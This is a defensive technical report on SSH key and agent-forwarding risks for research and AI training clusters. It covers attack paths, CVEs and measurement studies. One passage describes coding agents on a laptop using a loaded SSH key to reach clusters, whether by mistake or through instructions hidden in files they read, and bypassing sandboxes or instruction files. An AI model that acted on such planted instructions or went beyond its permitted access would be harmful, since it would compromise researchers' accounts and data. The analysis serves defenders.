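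Session binding alone would not stop a malicious server that the key may log in to from using the key on another server. The malicious server could open a connection to the other server and sign that connection's session identifier with its own host key. The agent would then treat the session as belonging to the permitted server and sign the login, and the malicious server could use that signature at the other server. An earlier design by Miller had this flaw.

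Host-bound authentication closes the gap by adding the server's host key to the data that the agent signs. In the attack above, the signed data would contain the malicious server's host key, and the other server would reject the login because the key is not its own. Servers also need new software for this, except for logins that start on the laptop, where the agent can rely on the local SSH client to report the server correctly.

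#### An example

Anna uses one key for two clusters, North and South, and for a data archive. On the archive, the key opens both her own account, anna, and a shared account called transfer. She loads the key with three permissions:

- from the laptop to North's login node
- from the laptop to South's login node
- through North's login node to the archive, as user anna

She logs in to North with forwarding on, and the SSH client on her laptop binds the forwarded connection to North's host key. When she starts a copy to the archive, the SSH client on North adds a binding for the archive and sends the agent the login data to sign. The agent receives this as a request, forwarded through North, to log in to the archive as anna. The request matches her third permission, so the agent signs it.

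Now suppose that an intruder has root on North while Anna is connected.

| What the intruder tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Log in to South as Anna | The agent refuses, because the key may reach South only directly from the laptop. |
| Log in to the archive as transfer | The agent refuses, because the permission names only anna. |
| Remove the key or change its options | The agent refuses, because only the laptop may do this. |
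| Log in to the archive as anna | The agent signs, and the intruder is in. |

The last row shows the scheme's main limit, which is that the constraints cannot protect a destination that Anna needs for her own work. Once inside the archive, the intruder can read or delete her data and add their own key to her authorized_keys file, and the constraints have no effect on that new key. The constraints have still kept the intruder away from South and the shared account, which may matter a great deal.

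#### Caveats

The agent can verify the final destination much more reliably than the path. An intruder on North can use software that does not report the extra hop to relay the agent to a third machine, so Miller advises reading a permission as "through" a host instead of "from" it. An intruder can also replay binding messages to make the path look longer than it is. If Anna later allows the key to be used for logins from the archive to a fourth machine, she should assume that someone who controls North can reach that machine too.

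Constraints identify servers by host key rather than by the names Anna types, so her SSH software looks up each server's host key in known_hosts when she loads her own key. If a host key is missing or out of date, setup or login fails. Clusters often have several login nodes behind one name, and each may have its own host keys. Host certificates make this easier, because one signing key can cover all the nodes. To change a permission, Anna has to load her key again.

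When the agent refuses a request, it gives the reason only in debug logs, which are off by default. A researcher who sees only a failed login may well load the key again without constraints. SSH can also fall back to the key file on the laptop, as Edge points out, so Anna could still reach the archive directly by typing her passphrase. An intruder on North can't do this because the key file isn't there.

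For research work, the most awkward limit is on using GitHub from the cluster. After the first hop, the agent refuses any login request that doesn't include the server's host key, so a constrained key works only if GitHub's server supports host-bound authentication. Researchers should test this before relying on it. A constrained key also cannot sign Git commits, because those signatures include no destination for the agent to check.

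### CVE-2023-38408: an attack on the laptop

In July 2023, the security company Qualys disclosed CVE-2023-38408, a flaw that allowed an attacker who controlled a server to run code on the laptop through its forwarded agent. This contradicts the assumption made so far in this report that a malicious server can get signatures from the agent but cannot harm the laptop itself.

The cause was support for PKCS#11, a standard interface to smartcards and similar devices. To use such a device, the agent loads a software library supplied for it. At the time, requests to load a library could also come through a forwarded connection. The agent accepted only libraries from standard system directories on the laptop, so attackers could not send their own. But loading and unloading an ordinary library can have side effects, and Qualys found libraries whose combined side effects let an attacker run code.

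The attack needed particular libraries on the laptop and a user who forwarded an agent to the attacker's machine. Qualys demonstrated it on Ubuntu desktop systems. A successful attack removed the main advantage of forwarding, because code running under the researcher's account can copy the private key file and record the passphrase. It also reversed the usual direction of an intrusion, because one compromised login node could spread the attack to the laptops of everyone who forwarded an agent to it.

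OpenSSH 9.3p2 fixed the flaw and made the agent refuse requests from remote machines to load PKCS#11 libraries, unless the user allows them. The agent relies on session binding to identify remote requests. If someone forwards the agent with software that does not send the binding, the agent treats remote requests as local.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

That dependence caused another problem in August 2026. Users can lock an agent with a password, for example when they leave their desk. Until version 10.5, a locked agent also refused session-binding messages, according to OpenSSH (2026). The agent could then treat forwarded connections as local, which let a remote machine add PKCS#11 libraries and use keys despite their destination constraints. Since a locked agent does not sign, an attacker would presumably have had to open a connection during the lock and wait for the user to unlock the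 agent.

Debian (2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-73281, and JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1327* (2026) rates it low, at 3.5 out of 10. Everywan's *Locking the SSH agent disabled its own restrictions* argues that nobody will prioritize the fix with such a score. The low rating seems fair for most users, but it understates the problem for those who had set up constraints, because locking the agent, a sensible habit, switched off the protection they relied on.

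In October 2025, OpenSSH 10.1 moved agent sockets from the shared temporary directory to the user's home directory, both on the laptop and on servers that receive a forwarded agent (OpenSSH, 2025). The aim was to keep the agent away from programs that are allowed to read the temporary directory but not the home directory. This will help less on clusters, where Apptainer, a common container program, normally gives containers access to both directories. The socket file may now be visible on every node that mounts the home directory, but it works only on the machine that created it. Root on that machine can still use it.

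Agent forwarding is off by default in the client but allowed by default on the server. Administrators can disable it on the server, but before OpenSSH 10.0, released in April 2025, one setting meant to turn off all forwarding left agent forwarding on. Disabling it mainly prevents careless use, because users with a normal shell can install their own forwarding software.

The other agent changes are small. In April 2026, OpenSSH (2026) adopted standard names for the forwarding messages and fixed a bug that broke some restricted keys with certificates. In July, OpenSSH (2026) limited the length of user names in constraints so that an oversized one could not disrupt the agent. The November release in OpenSSH's *Release Notes* closes a password bypass on some Linux servers, but its only change to the agent fixes socket creation on some platforms. A forwarded agent still has destination constraints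 only if the user requests them.

### Coding agents on the laptop

On the laptop, too, any program running under the researcher's account can normally ask the SSH agent for signatures. These programs now include coding agents, in which a language model writes and runs commands for the user. If the researcher has loaded a key for a cluster into the SSH agent, a coding agent can log in there without seeing the private key or the passphrase. It might log in because the researcher asked it to, because the model made a mistake or because someone hid instructions in a file it read.

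Duke University's *Access via AI Agents* shows users how to let coding agents on their laptops run commands on the university's cluster over SSH. The setup sends the commands to a compute node and includes a text file with instructions for the agent never to use the login node directly. These instructions don't prevent the agent from doing so, because the researcher's key still opens the login node.

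Duke's setup also keeps a shared SSH connection open for 30 minutes after the last command, so that the coding agent doesn't have to log in each time. Other programs can join the connection through another socket on the laptop, and Duke warns that "anyone able to reach it inherits the connection". Joining requires no key or new signature, so a confirmation prompt or an empty SSH agent offers no protection during that half hour.

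A sandbox can limit what a coding agent reaches, but the user usually has to set it up. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox for shell commands is off by default. When it is on, commands can still read most files on the computer, including private keys, unless the user blocks access to those files. On Linux, an optional filter blocks sockets such as the SSH agent's. Ordinary SSH connections do not work inside the sandbox, so a researcher who follows Duke's instructions would have to let SSH commands run outside it.

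Giving the sandbox access to the SSH agent can unintentionally expose other sockets. According to Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a user on macOS can allow a single socket, but the setting available on Linux opens every socket the sandbox can see.

Destination constraints suit this case better than most. When loading a key into the SSH agent, a researcher can restrict it to logins from the laptop to one cluster, and the cluster's server needs no new software because this is the first hop. A coding agent that can use the SSH agent but cannot read the key files then cannot use that key to log in to the researcher's other accounts. If it can read an unencrypted key file, it can bypass the constraint by using the file directly.

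## Attack-path models: from one laptop to a training cluster

An intruder can combine these weaknesses by using a stolen key to enter a login node, exploiting a flaw there to gain access to other people's agents, and using those agents to enter other clusters. Defenders can model such a sequence as a graph, in which each account on each machine is a point and each usable credential is an arrow between two points. For example, if Ben's laptop holds a private key that his cluster account accepts, an arrow runs from his laptop account to his cluster account. An intruder who controls one point can reach every other point by following the arrows that lead from it.

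Some arrows last much longer than others. A key file's arrow remains until the server stops accepting the key, while a forwarded agent's arrows disappear when the researcher disconnects. A flaw that gives users root adds arrows from every user account on the machine to root until administrators patch it.

An intruder can sometimes follow an arrow from one account to another without a credential. If Ben can edit a training script that a colleague runs, an intruder in Ben's account can add code to the script, and that code will run under the colleague's account the next time the colleague runs it.

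A site can draw only part of its own graph, because an authorized_keys entry shows where an arrow ends but not where it starts. Arrows from the cluster to other centres are also hard to see, because the entries that accept the keys are in files at those centres.

### One path, step by step

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that intruders have used, each with its own identifier. The current version, v20, came out on 13 October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The table applies ATT&CK's terms to an intruder who has malware on Ben's laptop. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

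| Where | What the intruder does | ATT&CK technique | What the step requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Copies Ben's private key and records his passphrase | Private Keys (T1552.004) | Ben's laptop account |
| Login node | Logs in as Ben | SSH (T1021.004) | Ben's key |
| Shared file system | Copies checkpoints or edits training code | No SSH technique needed | Ben's cluster account |
| Shared file system | Adds a key to Ben's authorized_keys file | SSH Authorized Keys (T1098.004) | Ben's cluster account |
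| Login node | Becomes root | Depends on the flaw | Ben's cluster account and an unpatched flaw |
| Login node | Uses colleagues' forwarded agents | SSH Hijacking (T1563.001) | Root |
| Other clusters | Logs in as those colleagues | SSH (T1021.004) | Signatures from their agents |

Published cases are much more common for the start of this path than for the hijacking step. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) lists 23 examples of private-key theft, at least eight of which involve SSH keys, including 2026 malware such as CanisterWorm and Mini Shai-Hulud. In August 2026, MITRE's *Remote Service Session Hijacking* (2020) listed only one example of SSH hijacking, the malware MEDUSA. Intruders may rarely hijack agents, or investigators may rarely notice when they do. The catalogue isn't enough to tell which, because it lists published cases and does not measure how often each method is used.

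Agent hijacking also doesn't fit neatly into a single ATT&CK category. MITRE includes misuse of the agent's socket under SSH hijacking, which it distinguishes from an ordinary SSH login because the intruder takes over an existing session instead of creating a new one. With a forwarded agent, the intruder does both, using Ben's colleague's existing connection to get a signature and then opening a new session on another cluster. On that cluster, the attack appears only as a login with a valid account, the technique described in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1021.004 SSH*. If an incident team records only one of the two techniques, its record will omit either the hijacking or the new login.

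On rented GPU machines, an intruder may be able to add a key without logging in to the machine. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2020) describes how someone with access to a Google Cloud or Azure account can add SSH keys to a virtual machine through the provider's management interface. The intruder gains further privileges if the key is added for a more privileged user or if the machine has permissions that the cloud account lacks. A site that rents GPUs therefore needs to include its cloud accounts in the graph.

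### What a user account reaches and what needs root

An intruder with access to Ben's account does not need root to steal his work. If his group keeps its checkpoints in a directory that all members can read, the intruder can copy them. The intruder can also submit jobs to the GPU nodes, change any code Ben can edit, and use his agent if he is connected with forwarding on. They cannot normally read another group's files or use another person's agent.

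An intruder with root on the login node can also use every agent forwarded there and reach every home directory the node mounts. *High-Performance Computing Security*, a NIST threat analysis by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), explains that most file systems on research clusters rely on the operating system of each node that mounts them to enforce permissions. A file server can refuse requests from root, but the intruder can act as an ordinary user instead. Guo and colleagues add that, depending on the configuration, root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster.

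Installing updates promptly therefore does little to protect Ben's checkpoints from someone who has his key. It does much more to protect other groups and other centres, because the intruder usually needs root to reach those from Ben's account.

### An illustrative calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a cluster has 50 researchers, of whom 15 forward their agents, and each of the 15 logs in on any given day with probability 0.6. An intruder with root on the login node can expect to reach

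15 × 0.6 = 9 agents in one day, and

15 × (1 − 0.4^7) ≈ 15 agents in a week.

Now suppose that 10 people leave each year with 4 authorized_keys entries each, and administrators remove 90% of these. After three years, 120 × 0.1 = 12 leftover entries remain. If each entry has its own private key and each key leaks with probability 2% a year, the chance of at least one leak in the following year is

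1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 21.5%.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Five researchers forward their agents | 9 agents in a day, 15 in a week | 3 in a day, 5 in a week |
| Nine of the 15 log in every day and the other six never do | 9 in a day, 15 in a week | 9 in a day, 9 in a week |
| Each day's users are spread at random over four login nodes, and the intruder has root on one | 9 in a day, 15 in a week | About 2 in a day, 10 in a week |
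| Administrators remove 99% of leftover entries | 21.5% | About 2% |
| Administrators remove 50% of leftover entries | 21.5% | About 70% |
| Each key leaks with probability 0.5% a year | 21.5% | About 6% |
| Each key leaks with probability 5% a year | 21.5% | About 46% |

The number of people who forward their agents has the largest effect on how many agents an intruder reaches, but even a few can be enough for the intruder to reach another cluster. With three such people, each with a 60% chance of logging in on a given day, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%. Persuading 12 of the 15 to stop forwarding would greatly reduce the number of exposed accounts but would hardly delay the intruder's first login to another cluster.

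The risk from leftover entries is roughly the number of entries multiplied by the leak rate, as long as both are small, so halving either one roughly halves the risk. However, the site controls only the number of entries. The leak rate is also the least certain figure in the example, because the private keys are on machines that the site cannot inspect.

If the 12 entries belong to three people who each used one key for four accounts, only three private keys can leak. The chance of a leak falls to about 6%, but each leaked key opens four accounts.

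Suppose a usable root flaw is open half the time. An intruder who tries a leaked key only once has about an 11% chance over the year of getting both the key and root. An intruder who adds their own key and waits for the next flaw has a chance closer to the full 21.5%. Persistence therefore makes slow updates more dangerous, even if the original leftover entry is gone by the time the flaw appears.

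### Which arrows each control removes

| Control | Arrows it removes | Arrows that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Strong passphrase | From a stolen key file or backup to the accounts it opens | From a laptop where malware can record the passphrase or use the agent |
| Second factor at the login node | From a copied or leaked key to the login node | From sessions that are already open |
| ProxyJump instead of forwarding | From the login node to the researcher's other accounts through the agent | From root on the login node to shared home directories |
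| Destination constraints | From the login node to servers outside the key's permissions | From the login node to permitted servers |
| Removal or expiry of old entries | From former members' machines to the cluster | From current members' machines |
| authorized_keys files that only root can edit | From the intruder's computer to a user's account through a key added without root | From the intruder's computer if they have root and add a key |
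| Prompt updates | From user accounts to root through known flaws | From user accounts to everything those users can already read or edit |

None of these controls fully protects Ben's checkpoints from an intruder who has compromised his laptop. Malware can wait until Ben logs in, even if he uses a second factor, and then use his open connection. To limit the damage, the site has to reduce what his account can do, for example by moving finished checkpoints to storage that he can't change and requiring a colleague to approve changes to shared training code. Neither measure stops the intruder from copying a checkpoint that Ben still needs to read.

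MITRE recommends disabling agent forwarding on systems that don't need it, which removes the arrows to other centres in the attack-path model. It also advises against using SSH agents unless they are "properly protected", but doesn't explain what protection is enough. That advice is hard to apply on a laptop, because a researcher without an agent has to type the key's passphrase for every connection and may well remove the passphrase instead.

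### Standards for research clusters

Standards for research clusters cover most of this path but rarely mention SSH. In their 2024 analysis, Guo and colleagues mention it only twice, once for a tool that mounts remote directories and once in a warning that boot images for diskless nodes may contain SSH keys. They don't discuss agent forwarding or authorized_keys files, but they warn about session hijacking on login nodes and note that file permissions are often the main barrier between users.

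Guo and colleagues also describe administrators logging in to a user-facing node and then connecting from there to the management servers. This implies another attack route, because an intruder with root on that node may be able to use an administrator's forwarded agent to reach the same servers. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate access paths for administrators and users, which would remove this route.

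The 2025 draft overlay by Guo and colleagues adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to research clusters. It doesn't mention SSH, but its rules for multi-factor authentication affect this attack path. It requires a second factor when a user enters the cluster or changes identity inside it, but allows connections between nodes under the same identity without one. This stops an outsider who has only a leaked key, but not necessarily an intruder who is already inside. Someone who uses a colleague's agent to reach another node appears there as the colleague, so nothing marks the login as a change of identity.

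Long sessions are another compromise in the draft. Guo and colleagues note that sites often never ask users to authenticate again, because that would interrupt their work. They suggest tools such as tmux, which keep programs running after the user disconnects. If researchers do disconnect, this would also reduce the time a forwarded agent is exposed.

Some of the draft's assumptions fit a government laboratory better than a university. Guo and colleagues assume that organisational policy covers the computers people use to reach the cluster and requires malware protection on them, but a university can rarely check this for a visiting student's personal laptop. Guo and colleagues also limit integrity checks to system software and information, excluding files that users manage. On an ordinary cluster, that would leave out Ben's authorized_keys file and his training scripts, which an intruder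 in his account would most want to change.

The draft overlay gives little help with key sprawl. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1098.004 SSH Authorized Keys Mappings* links the attack technique of planting keys to NIST controls on managing authenticators and cryptographic keys. Guo and colleagues include both controls, and the control covering people who leave, but add no guidance for clusters. The general rules still apply, but each site has to work out how to enforce them. The final overlay (Guo, Licata and colleagues, May 2026) adapts 60 controls, the same number as the draft.

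### Threat models for AI developers

Threat models for AI developers focus on what an intruder might steal, and treat SSH keys as one of many kinds of credential. RAND (2024) examined how developers could protect the weights of their most capable models, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The study identifies 38 ways to attack the weights and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND drew on ATT&CK but did not organise the attacks by ATT&CK's categories, so readers cannot match them directly to the steps in Ben's path.

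The study covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so it excludes an intruder who changes Ben's training code. RAND also assumes that the weights take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice, and that most uses do not require unrestricted access to them. Anthropic relied on the same size advantage in May 2025, when it announced limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. Both assumptions are weaker on a university cluster. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and an intruder could copy it out over a one-gigabit connection in about two minutes. Researchers often need to read whole checkpoints to resume training.

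RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the laptop path. It covers the theft of techniques and design knowledge, which exist in code, documents and people's heads. It lists 44 kinds of attack, 38 of them from the earlier study. Several match steps in Ben's path, including malicious code on researchers' workstations, exposed credentials, the use of one system to gain access to another, and poorly protected copies such as old checkpoints. The discussion of exposed credentials names API keys and access tokens but not SSH keys, although the same reasoning applies.

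Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their main principle, which in the graph means fewer arrows between groups and systems. They also allow a developer to protect its weights more strictly than its algorithmic knowledge, but that works only if the two are separate in practice. If one SSH key opens both the code repository and the checkpoint directory, an intruder who steals it from a less protected laptop can reach both.

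The strictest proposal removes interactive access across some boundaries. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that run trained models behind data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. SSH cannot work across a data diode because the client and server have to exchange messages. Researchers need that exchange to debug training runs, so a training cluster that adopted this design would have to give up much of its ordinary way of working.

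## Measurements: unencrypted, forgotten and planted keys on real machines

The calculation in the previous section used invented figures. Researchers have measured some of the real figures, though in very different settings: volunteers' servers, company networks, the public internet, code-hosting sites and container images.

### Unencrypted keys in an early survey

*Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting* (Schechter, Jung and colleagues, 2006) reported the first survey of SSH keys and known_hosts files across many institutions. The survey script recorded the servers in each known_hosts file and checked whether each private key file was encrypted. Volunteers ran it on their own account or, if they were administrators, on every account on a machine. Across 173 machines and 2,477 accounts, the script found 447 private key files, of which 276 (61.7%) were unencrypted.

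The volunteers were not a random sample. Some may have been more careful than average and others may have joined because they suspected a problem, so the bias could run either way. Nearly all the accounts (2,359) were on 63 machines where an administrator ran the script. The survey therefore mostly describes shared machines, where people often leave keys without a passphrase so that scripts can run unattended. The share of unencrypted keys may have been lower on laptops.

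Keys were also less common then. There were 447 key files for 2,477 accounts, so at most 18% of the accounts had one, and most users presumably logged in with passwords. Many research centres now require keys, so a survey from 2006 can't show how many of their users set a passphrase. Still, 73 of the 173 machines had .edu addresses, so this survey is closer to research computing than most later counts.

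### Where a stolen known_hosts file leads

Schechter and colleagues use the term "address harvesting" for an intruder's search of known_hosts files for further targets. They cite logs from a site attacked in 2004 that showed connections to the servers in a known_hosts file immediately after the intruder read it.

The files in the survey listed 12,035 different addresses, 36% of which appeared in accounts that also contained an unencrypted key. It is unknown how many of those servers the unencrypted keys opened, because the script never tried to log in and the users may have had a password or a different key there.

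The files of the most connected 5% of users contained over 75% of the addresses. Four machines each had more than 100 users and more than 1,000 addresses, and Schechter and colleagues inferred that these were gateways. A cluster's login node has much the same role, so an intruder with root there would probably find an unusually large number of addresses.

Schechter and colleagues then followed the entries from machine to machine. From the median machine, an intruder could reach more than a hundred others in two steps and about 2,000 in three. These figures assume the intruder can break into every server on the way, for example through a flaw in the SSH software. Someone with only stolen keys would reach fewer machines. But the real network was larger than the researchers' map, because they could not see beyond a server unless a volunteer had submitted data from it.

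An intruder who doesn't harvest addresses can try them at random. Schechter and colleagues estimated that one known_hosts entry saves an intruder between 10 and 2,000 attempts at finding an SSH server. It saves far more attempts if the server must accept a particular stolen key. Even if 1,000 remote accounts accepted the key, finding the first one would take over two million random attempts on average, and that much traffic is easy to notice.

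### Hashing the server names

Schechter and colleagues sent a draft to the OpenSSH developers in February 2005, and OpenSSH 4.0 introduced hashing of known_hosts the following month. A hashed entry contains a random salt and a hash of the server's name instead of the name itself. The client can still recognise a server by hashing its name with the salt from each entry until it finds a match, but an intruder can no longer simply read the list of servers.

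The intruder can still guess the hashed addresses and names. Finding an unknown IPv4 address takes about two billion hash calculations on average, which took considerable effort in 2005 but takes a modern graphics card seconds. Addresses close to the compromised machine take far fewer calculations, at most 256 for its immediate neighbours. Names of research clusters are easier still to guess because the centres print them in their user guides, and the intruder could test a list of well-known login nodes against a hashed file almost instantly.

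Schechter and colleagues also proposed a stronger version that includes the server's host key in the hash. An intruder would then have to contact each suspected server to get its key, which is slower and leaves traces, but the client could no longer distinguish a server whose key had changed from one it had never seen. OpenSSH chose the simple version and leaves it off by default. Even when known_hosts is hashed, the same names usually appear in readable form in the client configuration file or the command history. Hashing is worth switching on, but it can't be relied on to hide a researcher's other accounts.

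### Unused entries in company inventories

The best-known figures from inside companies come from Tatu Ylonen, who invented SSH and founded SSH Communications Security, which sells key-management software. His paper *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (2019) draws on work with dozens of large enterprises. In many of them, about 90% of the authorized_keys entries were no longer in use, and some were 10 to 20 years old. About 10% of entries gave root or similar access, and the vast majority of private keys had no passphrase. Ylonen does not report what share of entries had no owner, but he mentions organisations with many times more obsolete entries than employees. He estimates that only one or two of the companies could have replaced all their keys reasonably quickly after a theft.

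SSH Communications Security's *SSH Key Management* describes one such inventory. On 15,000 servers at one customer, the company found three million keys that granted access. Again, 90% were unused and 10% gave root access. The average of 200 keys per server is at the top of the range of 8 to 200 that Ylonen's *SSH User Key Management Draft & Meeting Summary* gives for large organisations.

All these numbers come from people selling a product, and the matching percentages may describe some of the same customers, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Companies that pay for an inventory may also be the ones with the worst problems. The unused share also depends on how long the monitoring lasts, because a key used only for an annual recovery exercise looks unused for most of the year. These limitations don't make the figures wrong, and Ylonen had access to systems that few outside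 researchers see. Even if the true share were half as large, these companies would have over a million forgotten entries.

The 90% figure is unlikely to hold for a small research cluster. If the 50 researchers from the earlier example each have four entries in use, there are 200 used entries, and the cluster would need another 1,800 unused ones to reach 90%. The ten people who leave each year leave behind four entries each, so this would take 45 years even if nobody ever removed one. Companies reach such numbers mainly because automated processes install keys on thousands of servers at once. The same could happen at a research centre, for example if it copied an old image with many keys to every node.

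Ylonen also cites a study by Balduzzi and colleagues of machine images in Amazon's cloud. About a thousand images already contained authorized_keys entries when customers started them, and more than two hundred contained recoverable private keys. Anyone who starts a rented GPU machine from a public image should first check the image for authorized_keys entries.

### Keys that attackers planted

Intruders also add their own public keys to accounts, and *Catch-22* (Munteanu, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to count some of them from outside. The method uses the query at the start of a public-key login, which requires no signature. Anyone who has an attacker's public key can therefore check whether an account on a server accepts it, without having the private key or being able to log in.

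The security company Bitdefender supplied 52 public keys from incidents, malware and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers). Between April and July 2024, Munteanu and colleagues checked whether servers across the internet would accept each key for the user names root, admin and udatabase, on the standard port 22 and a common alternative, 2222. They found more than 21,700 compromised systems in 144 countries, or roughly one in 800 of the 16.9 million they could test.

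Some servers accept any key. They may be honeypots, or they may run unusual software, such as a prototype that accepted every Ed25519 key. To identify them, the researchers first asked each server about a control key that they had just generated, so no server could have it on its list. Each control key was of the same type as the attackers' keys in that round, since a server might accept all keys of one type only. The researchers excluded the roughly 44,000 servers that accepted a control key. Another 8.3 million timed out or returned errors, so the study has no results for them.

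*European Research Team Awarded for Detecting More Than 16,000 Compromised Servers*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, gives a lower total, which other press accounts repeat. The difference probably comes from counting host keys instead of addresses.

| Count by Munteanu and colleagues | Number |
|---|---|
| IPv4 addresses, port 22 | 21,061 |
| IPv6 addresses, port 22 | 163 |
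| Addresses, port 2222 | 480 |
| Sum of these addresses | 21,704 |
| Different host keys, port 22 | 16,753 |

Counting addresses overstates the number of machines, because one machine can have several addresses or change its address during a scan that took 37 days for a single port. Counting host keys can understate it, because machines can share a key. Ylonen has seen an organisation with 30,000 machines that all used the same host key. The real number of machines could be close to either count.

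Some matches were not break-ins. Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, accepted several of the keys, most likely because the attackers had uploaded them to their own accounts there. Another key appeared on servers that its owners may have rented. A single key produced 16,535 of the 22,938 matches on port 22, so the total mostly reflects one attacker's activity.

The scan probably also missed many compromised systems. It could find only the 52 keys on its list, so it would miss an attacker who used a new key for each machine, although Munteanu and colleagues argue that few would bother. It could not reach machines behind a gateway, which on many clusters include every compute node. It also skipped networks whose owners had opted out. One European hosting company with about 2.8 million addresses opted back in at the researchers' request, and its network had almost 1% of all the compromised systems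 found.

For research clusters, the scan's biggest limitation is that it checked only three user names. Those names cover 83% of the compromises in Bitdefender's records, but the records come largely from mass attacks on badly protected machines. An intruder who enters a cluster with Ben's stolen key would add a new key to Ben's account, which the scan did not check. Munteanu and colleagues found few compromised machines in university networks, which suggests that few universities leave root open to the internet with a known attacker's key installed. It is hardly evidence that nobody has planted keys in researchers' accounts.

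The same query can also reveal where a researcher has accounts. GitHub publishes its users' public keys, so anyone can take a researcher's key, guess the user name and ask a cluster's login node whether the account accepts the key. A positive reply gives no access, but it discloses the information that hashing known_hosts hides. According to Munteanu and colleagues, OpenSSH's developers regard this as intended behaviour. Using a separate key for GitHub prevents the disclosure.

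### Public keys on code-hosting sites

Those published keys are also the largest source of data on which key types people use. Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, collected them from GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad in June 2023 and again in January 2025. The second collection contained 17.1 million different keys. The study's headline figure of 31.6 million is the sum of both collections, so it counts many keys twice.

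| Key type | GitHub, 2015 | GitHub, 2023 | GitHub, 2025 | All three sites, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 97.67% | 61.53% | 50.82% | 60.80% |
| Ed25519 | 0.02% | 37.46% | 48.24% | 38.39% |
| ECDSA | 0.07% | 1.01% | 0.94% | 0.74% |
| DSA | 2.24% | 0% | 0% | 0.07% |

Users had followed the advice to move from RSA to Ed25519. If the doubts about Ed25519 that arose in December 2026 prove justified, about 6.5 million keys in the 2025 collection will need replacing. Few users had moved their keys to hardware devices, which held less than 1% of the Ed25519 keys and about 3.5% of the most common kind of ECDSA key.

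Very few keys had known weaknesses. In the 2025 collection, Bäumer and colleagues found 139 keys that came from faulty random-number generators, many of them from a Debian bug fixed in 2008, and 149 RSA keys with small or shared factors. Many of these RSA keys had probably been mistyped or miscopied, which made them useless to their owners. Another 98 RSA keys were short enough to break with the methods of the time.

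That last number is now too low because Bäumer and colleagues set the cutoff at 829 bits, the factoring record when they wrote. Their collection contained 77,438 RSA keys shorter than 2048 bits, and the 1024-bit ones among them are now at risk too. When the researchers tested the three sites in January 2025, all of them still accepted new 1024-bit keys, as well as RSA keys with the old Debian flaw.

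A public key doesn't show whether its private key has a passphrase, so even 17 million public keys cannot be used to update the 61.7% figure from 2006. Many of them will also belong to abandoned accounts. People who use a separate key for their cluster, as they should, will not have uploaded that key.

### Agents that sign anything

Bäumer and colleagues also tested 24 SSH clients and a range of agents in the laboratory. None of the agents checked what it was signing, so unless the user has set up constraints, a server with access to a forwarded agent can have it sign any data, including data unrelated to a login. Two clients, AbsoluteTelnet and Tectia SSH (a product of Ylonen's company), forwarded the agent by default. The maker of AbsoluteTelnet plans to change the default.

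The most serious flaw was in PuTTY, a popular Windows client. For each ECDSA signature, the client needs a new secret number, and anyone who learns enough about these numbers can calculate the private key. PuTTY derived them from a 512-bit hash, so for keys on the 521-bit curve P-521, the first nine bits were always zero. The researchers could recover the private key from 58 signatures more often than not, and from 60 every time. The calculation took about a minute.

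Signatures travel inside the encrypted connection, so an outsider cannot collect them, but the server can. A compromised login node could gather 60 of them from a researcher who logs in twice a day for six weeks. If the researcher forwards an agent with the same flaw, as PuTTY's own agent had, an intruder on the node could request 60 signatures in a row and recover the key. This is an exception to the rule that a forwarded agent never exposes the key itself. PuTTY fixed the flaw in version 0.81 in 2024, but the update doesn't protect a key that has already made enough signatures, so anyone who used a P-521 key with an older version should replace it.

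ECDSA keys of all kinds make up less than 1% of the collection, so few people will have been affected. But the flaw went unnoticed for years in widely used software, and following every rule about passphrases would not have protected a researcher's key.

### Private keys in container images

Researchers often run software in containers, which start from an image containing the program and everything it needs. An image can also include a private key that its creator copied in by mistake. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) searched 337,171 public images and found 52,107 private keys after filtering out known test keys.

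Most of these were not login keys. The largest group were SSH host keys, which the SSH server software creates automatically when it is installed. Anyone who installs it while building an image therefore publishes the host keys with the image, and someone who downloads the image can impersonate any server that still uses them. Dahlmanns and colleagues found 240 SSH servers on the internet with host keys from public images. They also found keys in the directory that normally holds root's login keys. These might open other machines, but the researchers give no count.

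Automated searches of this kind produce many false alarms. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, scanned 52,895 of the most influential images on Docker Hub, the main public collection. Their search tool reported a private key in 40.2% of them. They checked a random sample of 1,100 of the tool's reports by hand, covering passwords and other secrets as well as keys. Only three looked like real credentials, and one of those was an SSH key, again a host key. Most of the false alarms were checksums, test files and examples from documentation.

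The 40.2% is therefore useless as an estimate of leaked keys. Dahlmanns and colleagues filtered their results much more thoroughly, so their count is more reliable, but they relied on file locations and lists of known test keys rather than checking each key by hand. Both studies also looked only at public images. A lab that builds an image for its own cluster has less reason to worry about its contents and may well leave a working key inside.

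### What a centre can count for itself

None of these studies measured GPU clusters separately, but a centre can measure some of this on its own machines. An administrator with root access can count the authorized_keys entries in every home directory and sort them by key type and length. If the server's logs go back a year, the administrator can compare the fingerprints in them with those entries to find keys that nobody used during that year. They can also search the home directories for unencrypted private keys, as GSI already does.

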